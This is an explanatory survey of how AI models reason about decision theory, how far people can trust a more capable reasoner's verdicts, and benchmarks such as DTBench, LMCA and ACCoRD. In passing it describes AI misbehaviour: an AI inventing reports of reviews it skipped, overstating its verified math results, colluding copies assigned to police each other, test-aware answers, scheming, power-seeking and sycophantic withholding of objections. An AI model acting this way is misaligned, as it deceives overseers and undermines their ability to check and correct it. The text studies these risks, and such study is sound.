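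The researchers suggest giving the model an outside source of random numbers, so that it can follow a mixed policy without learning to randomise internally. Another option is to tell the model to use CDT during the training games. It might then treat causal reasoning as part of the instructions and stop using it when they are removed. The researchers warn that these instructions could also lead the model to do more causal reasoning during training, which the training would then reinforce.

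They think a preference for CDT matters because it could affect how well models cooperate. Misaligned models that follow CDT might find some strategies for seizing power harder to carry out. But they might also be more likely to start "turf wars" with other AI systems inside a company, which could weaken the company's security.

### Why stronger models tend to reject CDT

Kimi's shift ran against the general trend. Asked the same question about the correct decision theory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in 100 of 100 samples. Fable often added that it favoured the wider family of theories that includes FDT. Even Kimi mostly favoured FDT or UDT over EDT when it didn't choose CDT.

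The trend was already visible in 2024, when Oesterheld and colleagues published the dataset behind DTBench. Models that scored higher on the capability questions also tended to give answers that agreed with EDT. The researchers tested whether all models lean equally towards EDT and better ones are simply better at working out what it recommends. They compared answers to capability and attitude questions about the same scenario, and found that a model's overall capability still helped to predict its attitude after they accounted for how well it understood that scenario.

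Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same link among recent Anthropic models. Giving a model more computation to think before answering also increased its understanding and its agreement with EDT. In other results from 2026, the correlation between capability and rejecting CDT was 0.97 for Anthropic's models and about 0.8 for all the models tested, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

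Nobody knows why newer models favour CDT less. Better reasoning might be the cause, but newer models also differ from older ones in many other ways, and among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts attitudes as well as capability does. Developers may have trained newer models on more text from LessWrong, where most people favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, or on the answers of other models that had already learned that view. Because models may have learned from the same sources, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

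Describing these models as followers of EDT is also misleading. DTBench labels the answers that EDT and CDT favour but not those of FDT, which usually agrees with EDT on these questions. Anthropic examined 102 responses in which Mythos 5 explicitly considered what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times. This suggests that FDT describes the model's attitudes better than EDT does, although Anthropic had no expert labels to check whether Mythos 5 had understood FDT correctly in each case.

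Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, were less tidy, because it departed from EDT mostly in ways that FDT doesn't explain. Leaving aside questions that also tested something other than the model's preferred theory, Cooper found 17 on which it did not fully agree with EDT. If Opus 4.7 had been following FDT, the two theories should differ on most of these, but Cooper judged that they agree on 13, even if the agent can bind itself in advance. One of the 13 was a disguised version of the smoking lesion. Both theories permit smoking in that case, given the tickle defence, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking.

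### Whether models act on what they endorse

A model's stated view is limited evidence of what it will do. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes in Newcomb's problem when the prompt used its default wording, but took one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Taking both boxes is hard to reconcile with its naming FDT, which recommends taking one, 100 times out of 100. Its answer to the default wording may partly reflect what it predicts experts would say.

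In early 2026, someone asked seven models for their own answers to Newcomb's problem, and all of them took one box. The tester then cut the million-dollar prize to $1,001, only a dollar more than the $1,000 in the clear box. With the smaller prize, even EDT recommends taking both boxes unless the predictor is more than 99.95 percent accurate. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both. Grok 4 calculated that one box was worth about $990 and two about $1,010. Both EDT and CDT recommend two boxes on those figures, but Grok still chose one. The test was small and the wording may have influenced the answers, but Grok's response shows that a model can favour an answer to a famous puzzle without following the theory that supports it.

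The experiment by Kundu and colleagues, in which most models cooperated with a player they were told was identical, is closer to a task, but the payoffs were still only numbers in a prompt that openly described the game. An agent bidding in a market may not be told that its competitor runs on the same model, and it may never think about decision theory. It could then choose like a CDT agent because it overlooked the connection between its choice and its competitor's, even if it would endorse a different theory when asked.

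High stakes might change a model's behaviour again. A model that gives some weight to both EDT and CDT could take one box for a million dollars but both boxes for $1,001, because one-boxing has almost no advantage under EDT when the prize is that small. A model might also think longer about an important decision, and more thinking led Anthropic's models to agree with EDT more often. But we can't infer the size of either effect from questions about imaginary money.

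Models may also give the answer they think a familiar puzzle calls for. When Mythos 5 received a version of the termite letter in which a company faced a scandal, it explained why an EDT agent would pay and an FDT agent would not. It then identified the problem as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, wrote that the expected answer was "No", and refused to pay. Anthropic says the choice may partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested. Real blackmail would not match a published problem, so the model would have no expected answer to look for.

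## What would justify trusting a reasoner more capable than oneself?

Claude Fable 5 named FDT as the correct decision theory 100 times out of 100, but people who don't know which theory is correct can't tell how strongly this supports FDT. Someone who accepts an expert's answer usually has reasons besides the answer itself to think the expert is reliable. Such reasons are harder to find when an AI reasons about decision theory better than its builders do, and the builders also need to be clear about what they are trusting.

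### The theory, the process and the report

Suppose developers tell an AI to choose its own decision theory by writing down the best arguments for each candidate, having twenty reviewers look for mistakes, and adopting the candidate with the fewest unanswered objections. The AI later reports that it has done this and chosen a theory. The developers could trust the theory itself, the process that selected it, or the report that the AI followed the process, and any one of these can be flawed even if the other two are sound.

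The AI might follow a good process and report it honestly, but adopt a bad theory because all twenty reviewers missed the same flaw, just as a fair trial can convict an innocent person. Or the developers might have designed a bad process, such as picking the theory with the most supporters on an internet forum, and the AI could follow it, report it honestly, and reach the correct theory by luck. Finally, the AI might skip the reviewers, reach the correct theory by an equally careful method, and then describe reviews that never took place. That report does no harm by itself, but developers who learn to rely on such reports may later accept a false one about a worse theory.

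Only people who can't judge the theory directly need the process and the report. They have to rely on the process, but they mostly see the report because they won't have time to read all of the AI's work.

A model's reports about its own work can be wrong even in mathematics, where checking is easiest. *What comes with cheap math* describes a project in which Claude Opus 4.8 developed results about trust and checked them with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Several times, the researcher found big gaps between what the model claimed in English and what Lean had verified, and expects to find more. Lean also can't check whether a theorem's assumptions fit the real world.

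An AI may also have a stake in the answer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman imagines someone asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and getting a proposal that favours OpenAI. Similarly, an AI that wanted to avoid supervision would have a reason to tell its developers that copies assigned to police one another ought to cooperate with each other.

### When to defer to an expert

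Philosophers often express deference to an expert as a formula:

P(A | the expert's probability for A is x) = x

If I learn that the expert's probability for A is x, mine should become x too. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, I should be 70 percent confident of rain, whatever I thought before. This assumes the forecaster has all of my relevant evidence. If I can already see rain through the window, I shouldn't lower my confidence to 70 percent.

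A track record can support this kind of trust. If it rained on about 700 of the 1,000 days when a forecaster said 70 percent, I have good reason to adopt her next forecast. Agreement between experts can also help, if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose I think yes and no are equally likely answers to a question, and two advisers are each right 80 percent of the time. If one says yes, I should be 80 percent confident, which is odds of 4 to 1. If both say yes independently, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so I should be about 94 percent confident. But if the second adviser just repeats the first, I should stay at 80 percent. I can also check parts of an expert's work. Someone who doesn't understand tax law can still add up the figures in an accountant's return, and a mistake there is a reason to doubt the rest.

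#### Track records

We can't check whether evidential decision theory is correct the way we can check whether it rained. An AI could build up a record of winnings, but people would disagree about what the record meant. If an AI took one box in 1,000 rounds of Newcomb's problem, an evidential decision theorist would call its winnings an excellent record, while a causal decision theorist would say that it gave up $1,000 in every round.

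The AI might still earn trust through its performance in other fields. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes Shulman's plan to train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. Developers would test them on mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the most accurate ones questions whose answers nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan, but concedes that good reasoning about unverifiable questions may work differently, or may depend on starting from the right intuitions.

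Even a perfect forecasting record would not show whether an AI follows CDT or EDT, because the two theories predict the same winnings and disagree only about which figures should guide a choice. A good record in other areas would show that the AI seldom makes mistakes in calculating or weighing evidence. That is a reason to take its arguments about decision theory seriously, but not to adopt its conclusion with the confidence it reports.

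#### Agreement and checkable parts

Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting different AIs on the matters where they converge. The strongest AI models agree about decision theory more than human specialists do, but they probably learned from many of the same texts, so they are more like one adviser repeated than several independent ones. Their agreement would be better evidence if developers had trained them by different methods on texts with little in common.

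Much of the work in decision theory can be checked. Anyone can recalculate the expected winnings in Newcomb's problem, and a computer can check a proof that a theory is self-recommending under stated assumptions. The remaining question is whether to judge a theory by an agent's winnings over its whole life or by how it does in each decision it faces. Yudkowsky and Schwarz disagree about this, and neither has made a mistake that a calculation would reveal.

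### Recognising better philosophy than one's own

Bentham's Bulldog argues that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, it is easier to see that the philosopher Derek Parfit's work is very good than to match it. Human philosophers could therefore grade AIs' reasoning, whether or not they agreed with its conclusions, and developers could use the grades to improve the AIs. The improved AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models answer philosophical questions worse than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates. They think there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that an AI able to settle important moral questions correctly is possible.

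Mistakes could accumulate as the AIs improve. If each generation had a 90 percent chance of grading the next one well, the chance that ten in a row did so would be only about 35 percent. The grades could also reward skill that doesn't lead to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, and the same could be true of the ideal one-boxer and the ideal two-boxer.

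Selecting arguments for high grades creates a problem that Demski and Garrabrant discuss as *Goodhart's law*. Suppose that half of the variation in grades comes from the quality of the arguments and half from how persuasive they sound. An argument that scores 10 points above average will then typically be only 5 points better than average. Graders who know this can correct for it. But if an AI searches a vast number of arguments for the one that will score highest, it may find one unlike any whose faults the graders have learned to spot. Demski and Garrabrant think human judgement certainly couldn't be trusted on proposals optimised to look good to humans.

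One partial remedy is to start with a source of arguments that people trust on average and choose at random from the best 1 percent, instead of always taking the best. The average error among the selected arguments is then at most 100 times the source's average error. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an AI that chose this way would have no special reason to keep doing so when it built a successor.

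### Approving a successor one cannot predict

Demski and Garrabrant use the term *robust delegation* for the problem of building a more capable agent that will reliably pursue one's goals. The builder has all the power at first, because it decides what to build, but the successor is much more intelligent and so has the power afterwards. People face this problem when they build an AI, and an AI faces it when it rewrites itself. The successor might be malicious, but even if it isn't, nobody has worked out what it would mean to serve the goals of someone who is confused about them. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to helping a toddler, who can seem to want almost anything if one asks the right questions.

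The builder can't check a smarter successor by working out everything it will do. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) explains that if the builder could work out a successor's every action, the successor would be no smarter than the builder. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Vingean principle*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vingean reflection* is reasoning about a smarter agent without predicting its particular actions. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares) treats such reasoning as part of ensuring that a self-improving AI stays aligned with human interests.

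People do something similar when they plan a route through an unfamiliar city and leave the details of the driving to their later selves. But this kind of trust gets harder to justify as the later agent gains more freedom. Soares and Fallenstein think engineers could use present methods to verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that verifying the behavior of an artificial general running a war would be an entirely different problem.

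UDT makes this problem worse because it has the agent follow the plan its earlier, less capable self would have chosen. With 3 possible actions and 10 possible observations, there are 3^10 = 59,049 plans to compare, and with 20 observations about 3.5 billion.

### The Löbian obstacle

Researchers first studied this kind of trust in agents that act only on proofs. Soares and Fallenstein think this is a good place to start because engineers already use formal logic when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to switch on a faster successor that follows the same rule.

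1. The successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. The first agent can't find all of these proofs in advance, because it would then be doing the successor's work itself.
3. It therefore needs to prove a general claim, that whatever T proves to be safe really is safe.
4. For each action, this claim implies "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove that sentence only if it can also prove that the action is safe.
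5. So if T could prove the general claim, it could prove that *every* action is safe, including opening a dam above a town.

If T is reliable, it can't prove the general claim, so the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* point out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Applied to a false statement such as 0 = 1, Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

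*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes permission to take a particular action from general permission to delegate. An agent could check each of its successor's proofs as it arrived and approve one action at a time. But to delegate, it must approve in advance any judgement the successor might make.

#### Why trust weakens with each successor

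The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ adds the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve one that uses T₂, because it already assumes that everything T₂ proves is true. In the same way, T₂ can approve T₁, and T₁ can approve T₀. An agent that uses T₀ can't approve a successor that uses T₀ or anything stronger, so a chain that starts with T₁₀ stops after ten successors. Each successor assumes less than the one before, even if it runs on much faster hardware.

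*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* notes that this looks like a major problem for a human who wants to build a stronger reasoner. It suggests that an agent could believe in its logic from outside the logic, as people do, and then accept valid proofs from anyone. Someone replied that this only creates a larger system, which trusts the old one but still doesn't trust itself. In the example above, the agent would move from T₀ to T₁.

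Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to build an infinite sequence of agents that never fall below a chosen level of strength, each able to prove that it should switch on the next. But an agent that trusts its successors too easily runs into the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that must eventually press a button concludes each day that tomorrow's self will make sure it gets pressed, so it never presses it. Demski and Garrabrant say that a good solution has to avoid both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle, and that as of 2019 the results covered only limited kinds of agents, such as those that settle for a good enough outcome.

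*A simple model of the Löbstacle* studies a sequence of agents that all use the same system and can quit, continue or blow everything up. Whether they trust their successors depends on the order in which they consider these options. Trust fails if they must consider blowing everything up before they have correctly worked out what continuing would lead to. The post concludes that this isn't a robust foundation for trust.

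The obstacle may matter less outside such models. Programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs, even though no method can do this for every program, and current AI systems don't wait for proofs before they act. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) found that the most popular logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and proposed two sets of axioms that avoid it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still accepts that a self-improving system can't fully certify a redesigned successor, and therefore requires only approximate trust over a limited period.

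### Trust without proof

Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that many of these obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. But Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this observation in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. For people and AI, the question is whether people would have reason to wish they had built the AI differently.

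Suppose one of two roads will be open, with equal probability, and an agent's later self will see which. Taking the open road is worth 100 and taking the blocked one is worth nothing. If the agent rewrites itself now so that it always goes left, it can expect 50. If it leaves itself alone, it can expect 100, because it knows its later self will take whichever road is open. Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a UDT agent that knows how its later self will choose never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

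The conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions, one of which excludes cases in which the agent fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory in between and tells it which try it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. An early version of UDT chooses each press separately. If it is 80 percent sure that its other press will be red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green only $2. It can therefore press red both times and get $5 instead of $10, which would give it good reason to rewrite itself.

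Another assumption is that the agent never underestimates how good its later choice will be, even though it doesn't know what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. An unreviewed note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, argues that errors in this estimate don't grow through the proof. If the estimate were off by up to $10, no rewrite of itself could look more than $10 better to the agent than staying as it is. The agent would still need to learn to shrink the error.

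#### Logical induction

The usual theory of probability assumes that a reasoner already knows everything its beliefs imply, so it can't describe an agent that expects its later self to think of something new. *Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, drops this assumption. A logical inductor gives probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved, and revises them as it computes more. Nobody should be able to make a guaranteed profit by betting against these probabilities with a simple strategy and limited computation, which is a weaker requirement than ruling out guaranteed profits altogether. Over time, such a reasoner comes to defer to its own later beliefs in roughly the way the expert formula describes, and so recovers some of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for agents that rely on proof.

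A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation. This makes it hard to combine with UDT, which relies on the agent's initial beliefs. Demski and colleagues report that one attempt to combine them produced a version of UDT that was not very good.

Demski has since put less effort into perfecting decision theory. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile from a programme that trains AI safety researchers, explains that he now represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. This is close to the question builders need to answer. But *What comes with cheap math*, which describes work on this approach, acknowledges that the current model takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and ignores updateless reasoning. Anyone who used it to decide when to trust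 an AI about decision theory would therefore be assuming one side of the dispute from the start.

### Must the AI be good at philosophy?

Wei Dai thinks that people can't prepare an AI by solving every philosophical problem in advance, because it will meet urgent problems that nobody foresaw, such as how to bargain with other AI systems. Christiano had suggested that two equally powerful systems could join forces, take control of some resources and toss a coin later to decide who uses them. Dai objected that this could be a terrible deal for one of them. If a system values every extra unit of resources equally, an even chance of everything is as good as half. But if it values each doubling equally, winning the toss is only one doubling better than a half share, while losing is far more than one doubling worse. An AI with a fixed rule for such deals might be easy to exploit.

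Dai concludes that the AI itself must be competent at philosophy. But he thinks nobody understands how people make philosophical progress, only that some human brains seem to manage it. Without experiments or proofs to check their ideas, people's views tend to diverge. He notes that people are still confused about how expected utility applies to bargaining, many decades after the idea appeared. If people don't know what makes their own philosophy go well, they will find it hard to build that ability into an AI or to tell whether the AI has it.

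Soares and Fallenstein make a related argument about delegating tasks that nobody yet understands. A capable AI could probably be left to improve its own vision, because seeing better would help it achieve most goals. It would be much harder to ask an AI for good ways to revise one's confidence in a claim if nobody had yet developed probability theory. They also note that in 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could do it by searching a tree of possible moves. Someone with only Poe's understanding could not have said what a chess program was supposed to compute.

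One reply is that people already rely on methods they can't fully justify. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people know that the universe didn't appear five minutes ago with every sign of great age, though nobody can prove it. Bentham's Bulldog adds that evolution never rewarded anyone for getting Newcomb's problem right, yet it produced a general ability to reason that people can apply to philosophy. Developers might likewise produce an AI that is good at philosophy without understanding how it does it. In *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, Ambardekar argues that the evidence that reflection is unreliable concerns only people reflecting alone. If he is right, Dai's worry is weaker for people who reason together, and an AI could take part in those discussions.

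This reply shows that a complete justification is too much to ask, since by that standard people couldn't trust themselves either, but it doesn't show that they should trust any particular AI. People have to use their own reasoning, but they can decline to use an AI's. Human philosophers also make different mistakes and correct one another, whereas a developer can copy one AI's mistake onto many machines.

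Dai and Christiano also disagree about how well people must be able to deliberate. Christiano thinks that people who deliberate under reasonable conditions only need to be able to become somewhat wiser without losing their values. An AI would then need to understand how to protect their deliberation and their control over resources, which may take much less philosophical skill than solving their problems for them. Dai thinks people must be able to solve every important problem eventually, and to hold back from using their power until they have. Christiano's lower standard is easier to accept for mistakes that people can correct later than for a payment to a blackmailer or a permanent commitment.

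## How well do current AI models reason about decision theory?

The best AI models almost always know what each decision theory recommends, but they are less reliable at weighing philosophical arguments. If Wei Dai is right that an AI must itself be competent at philosophy, it needs to be good at both. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues at Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced the *Conceptual Reasoning Index*. It combines three tests to measure how well models handle questions that neither experiment nor proof can practically settle.

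| Test | What the model does | Items that count | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems | 407 questions | 20% | 100 |
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a stated position | 1,461 arguments | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences that ought to fit together | 567 constraints | 20% | 100 |

### Working out what a theory recommends

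People who disagree about which decision theory is correct can still agree on the answers to DTBench's capability questions. Suppose an agent can pay $10 to press a button, and will receive $100 if its exact copy in another room presses an identical one. EDT recommends pressing, because the agent can then expect that its copy will press too and that the agent will end up $90 ahead. CDT recommends keeping the $10.

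Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the 407 questions correctly. Guessing would score 40 percent, according to Epoch AI. Luck explains very little of Fable's result, because a model that could answer 97 percent of the questions and guessed the rest would also score about 98 percent. Memorization may explain some of the score, since Oesterheld and colleagues published an earlier version of the dataset in 2024 and newer models may have trained on it.

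### Judging arguments

No such answer key exists for which theory to accept, so Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, have models judge individual arguments instead. They think people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about whether an argument for it is good, especially if they can see what it is replying to. For example, utilitarians and their critics can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant to a defense of utilitarianism that covers only finite worlds.

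The resulting test is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). One of its positions tries to derive a moral conclusion from two facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what she believes. Three expert raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise contains a hidden "ought", since her beliefs can't all be true unless Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The same raters gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1.

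Raters score each critique on seven scales. *Centrality* measures how much the position would be weakened if the claims the critique attacks were false, and *strength* measures how far the critique refutes those claims. The overall rating starts from the product of the two, so a critique that half refutes a claim on which half the position depends starts at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The rater then adjusts this number for things like clarity, insight and errors. Appeals to authority add nothing to strength, so a critique of one-boxing that said only that most specialists take both boxes should get a strength of 0.

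According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A model that rated every argument 0.2 too high would get the same score, because adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the correlation. The estimated ceiling is 85 because the experts don't fully agree with one another.

### Giving consistent answers

ACCoRD asks separate instances of a model for probabilities or preferences, then checks whether the answers are consistent. One rule is that a claim must be at least as probable as that claim combined with another:

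P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose a model assigns a 30 percent probability to "CDT is correct" in one conversation and 35 percent to "CDT is correct and most philosophers will accept it by 2100" in another. If it bet at those odds, it would buy a ticket for $0.35 that pays $1 if both claims are true, and sell a ticket for $0.30 that pays $1 if CDT is correct. It would then lose at least $0.05 no matter which claims were true.

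Models generated nearly 14,000 of these constraints, of 18 types. Cooper and colleagues checked and approved 567, and only those count towards the index. If a model answers a set of questions inconsistently, they take that as a sign that people shouldn't trust its reasoning about those questions by default. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that people should trust it, because a model that answered "50 percent" to everything would satisfy the rule above, and convinced followers of CDT and EDT could both get full marks.

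### The best scores and what they leave out

As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Guessing scores 0. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, the weighted average of the three ceilings: 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. If that continues, Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start reaching its ceiling around August 2027, but they are very unsure about ACCoRD.

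General ability doesn't fully determine the ranking. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lead their companies' models on many other benchmarks, but none does so on this index.

The index also overstates how well models weigh arguments, because it includes a test they have nearly mastered. If Opus 5 had a perfect DTBench score, its average on the other two tests, weighted as in the index, would be (73.6 − 20)/0.8 = 67, compared with a ceiling of about 89. A model can therefore state reliably that CDT recommends two boxes and still misjudge whether "Why aren't you rich?" is a good objection to CDT. People could already use such a model to work out how an AI that follows EDT would treat a blackmailer, but they would have less reason to trust its opinion on whether an AI should follow EDT.

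A weakness of this comparison is that DTBench and LMCA differ in subject as well as task. LMCA's arguments cover ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind as well as decision theory. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced an early version, said that only a small minority of entries concerned AI safety or decision theory, but that this share would grow. A model might therefore be better or worse at judging arguments about Newcomb's problem than its LMCA score suggests.

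Longer reasoning also doesn't seem to help models much with judging arguments. In 2025 tests by Cooper and colleagues, models that reasoned at length before rating a critique did slightly better in some cases and slightly worse in others. The researchers' best guess was that developers had trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it didn't carry over to judging arguments.

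### Whose judgement the tests measure

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. There are only 2,140 ratings, so more than half of the arguments have just one. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, also uses a single reference rater to score its models on 747 of the critiques. Oesterheld wrote most of DTBench's questions and Cooper checked the answers, so most of the tests that make up 80 percent of the index depend on the judgement of two people.

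The raters took a lot of care. A rating takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour. For 52 of the arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters came to agree closely about the strength of one critique while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was right. This is good evidence for the idea behind LMCA, though it comes from a few people who know one another's work.

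Some disagreements remained. One position was that the state should move households until every district matches the country's ethnic make-up. One critique of it was that people have a right to choose where they live, and four raters scored this critique 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed about whether anyone who held the position would already have taken this objection into account.

Human raters also start out less accurate than the final agreement suggests. On the arguments that everyone rated, the raters' first attempts differed from the group's final average by between 0.064 and 0.149, using a measure that combines errors on all the scales. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.153, hardly more than the least accurate person. (The people also had an advantage, since their own final ratings went into the average.)

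Raters sometimes can't judge an argument in decision theory without taking sides. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a position may depend entirely on the claim that one ought to take one box, while the critique simply denies it. They found that this caused much less disagreement than differences in how people read a text, but concede that other raters might have produced different results. Schwarz would presumably give a high rating to the objection that FDT requires a man to refuse a blackmailer who will certainly ruin him, and Yudkowsky a low one. A model that matched one of them perfectly would score badly against the other, and neither score would show who was right. Agreement with careful experts is a reasonable sign of competence where those experts agree, but they disagree about which decision theory to choose.

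### Training a model to judge arguments

Expert ratings can also be used to improve models. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt with Qwen 3.6-27B, a model much weaker at this task than Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers asked it to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first, and averaged the digits weighted by the probability it gave to each. If it gave 60 percent to 7 and 40 percent to 8, for example, its rating was 7.4. Training then shifted these probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, which penalised large errors more than small ones. With this method, the experts didn't have to write example reasoning for every critique, which would have taken far longer than rating it.

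The researchers tested how well the model ranked critiques of the same position, using critiques it had not trained on. The penalty for putting two critiques in the wrong order was the difference between their expert ratings, so swapping critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 carried a penalty of 0.7, while swapping ones rated 0.45 and 0.43 carried a penalty of only 0.02. They divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways, and the trained model improved every time, closing about half the gap to Opus 4.8. More training could have improved it further. In one of the five divisions, the average error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data and to 0.053 after twelve, with only 262 critiques to learn from.

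Most of the improvement came from recognising bad arguments. In one test set, the untrained model gave a rating of 0.9 or higher to 29 percent of the worthless critiques written by AI models, but to only 10 percent of those written by people. After training, it rated none of them that high. Style might explain this change, since models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques in the dataset and the researchers' long critiques are almost always strong. But the gains persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques. When the researchers translated the critiques into Mandarin, the trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions. In a third, where it had already done better than the untrained model, longer training cut its error on the translations from 0.084 to 0.055.

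A judge like this could save people from reading a lot of fluent nonsense. It is less clear whether it could help them choose between CDT and FDT, which requires comparing the best arguments that able people have made for each. The researchers hope to use such judges to train other models to argue better, and expect those models to find ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Selecting arguments that human philosophers grade highly carries the same danger, but a program can test far more arguments against an automatic judge than against a person.

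Some people don't want models to get better at this. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from *scheming*, or secretly working towards goals their developers don't share. Supporters of research to improve this reasoning accept that it could make scheming more likely, but expect the benefit to safety work to outweigh that risk. If williawa is right, then once an AI is good enough at philosophy to choose its own decision theory, people should be slower to believe its account of that choice.

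### When a model agrees with the person asking

A model that judges arguments well can still be *sycophantic*, telling people what they want to hear. Cooper and colleagues worried that training models to please users could worsen their judgement even as they became more capable, and that safety training could make them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. In their tests, more capable models generally judged critiques better, so neither effect was strong enough to reverse the trend. But LMCA tests how a model rates a text when given rating instructions, not what it says to a user who has just explained why FDT must be right.

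Flattery makes a model's agreement much less informative. Suppose a user thinks their argument has an even chance of being sound, and shows it to a model that approves regardless half the time and otherwise judges such arguments with 80 percent accuracy. The model will approve 90 percent of sound arguments and 60 percent of unsound ones, so its approval should raise the user's confidence only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent, compared with 80 percent if it never flattered. Its criticism is still as informative as that of a model that never flatters, because it rejects an argument only when it has judged it. It rejects 10 percent of sound arguments and 40 percent of unsound ones, so a rejection should lower the user's confidence to 20 percent in either case.

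Users can reduce the effect of a model's tendency to agree with them by hiding their opinion, or by asking the same question twice while pretending to hold opposite views. A missing objection is harder to deal with. When users ask whether an argument for a decision theory has overlooked anything, they can often check an objection the model raises, but if it says the argument looks complete, they can't tell whether it searched well and found nothing, missed something, or withheld an objection that might disappoint them.

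### Whether a verdict is independent evidence

Training on games against its own copies made Kimi K2.6 more likely to call CDT correct, although it was given no new argument for CDT. Models' ethical views also seem to depend on who trained them. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, in which Benedict Brady gave models 100 everyday ethical dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 percent of requests that would have broken a moral duty, while Grok 4.2 was the most willing of the leading models to judge by outcomes. Claude was especially strict about honesty, and Anthropic's published constitution for Claude sets a higher standard of honesty than ordinary human ethics does. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted its ethical stance the most when instructed to use a particular kind of ethics.

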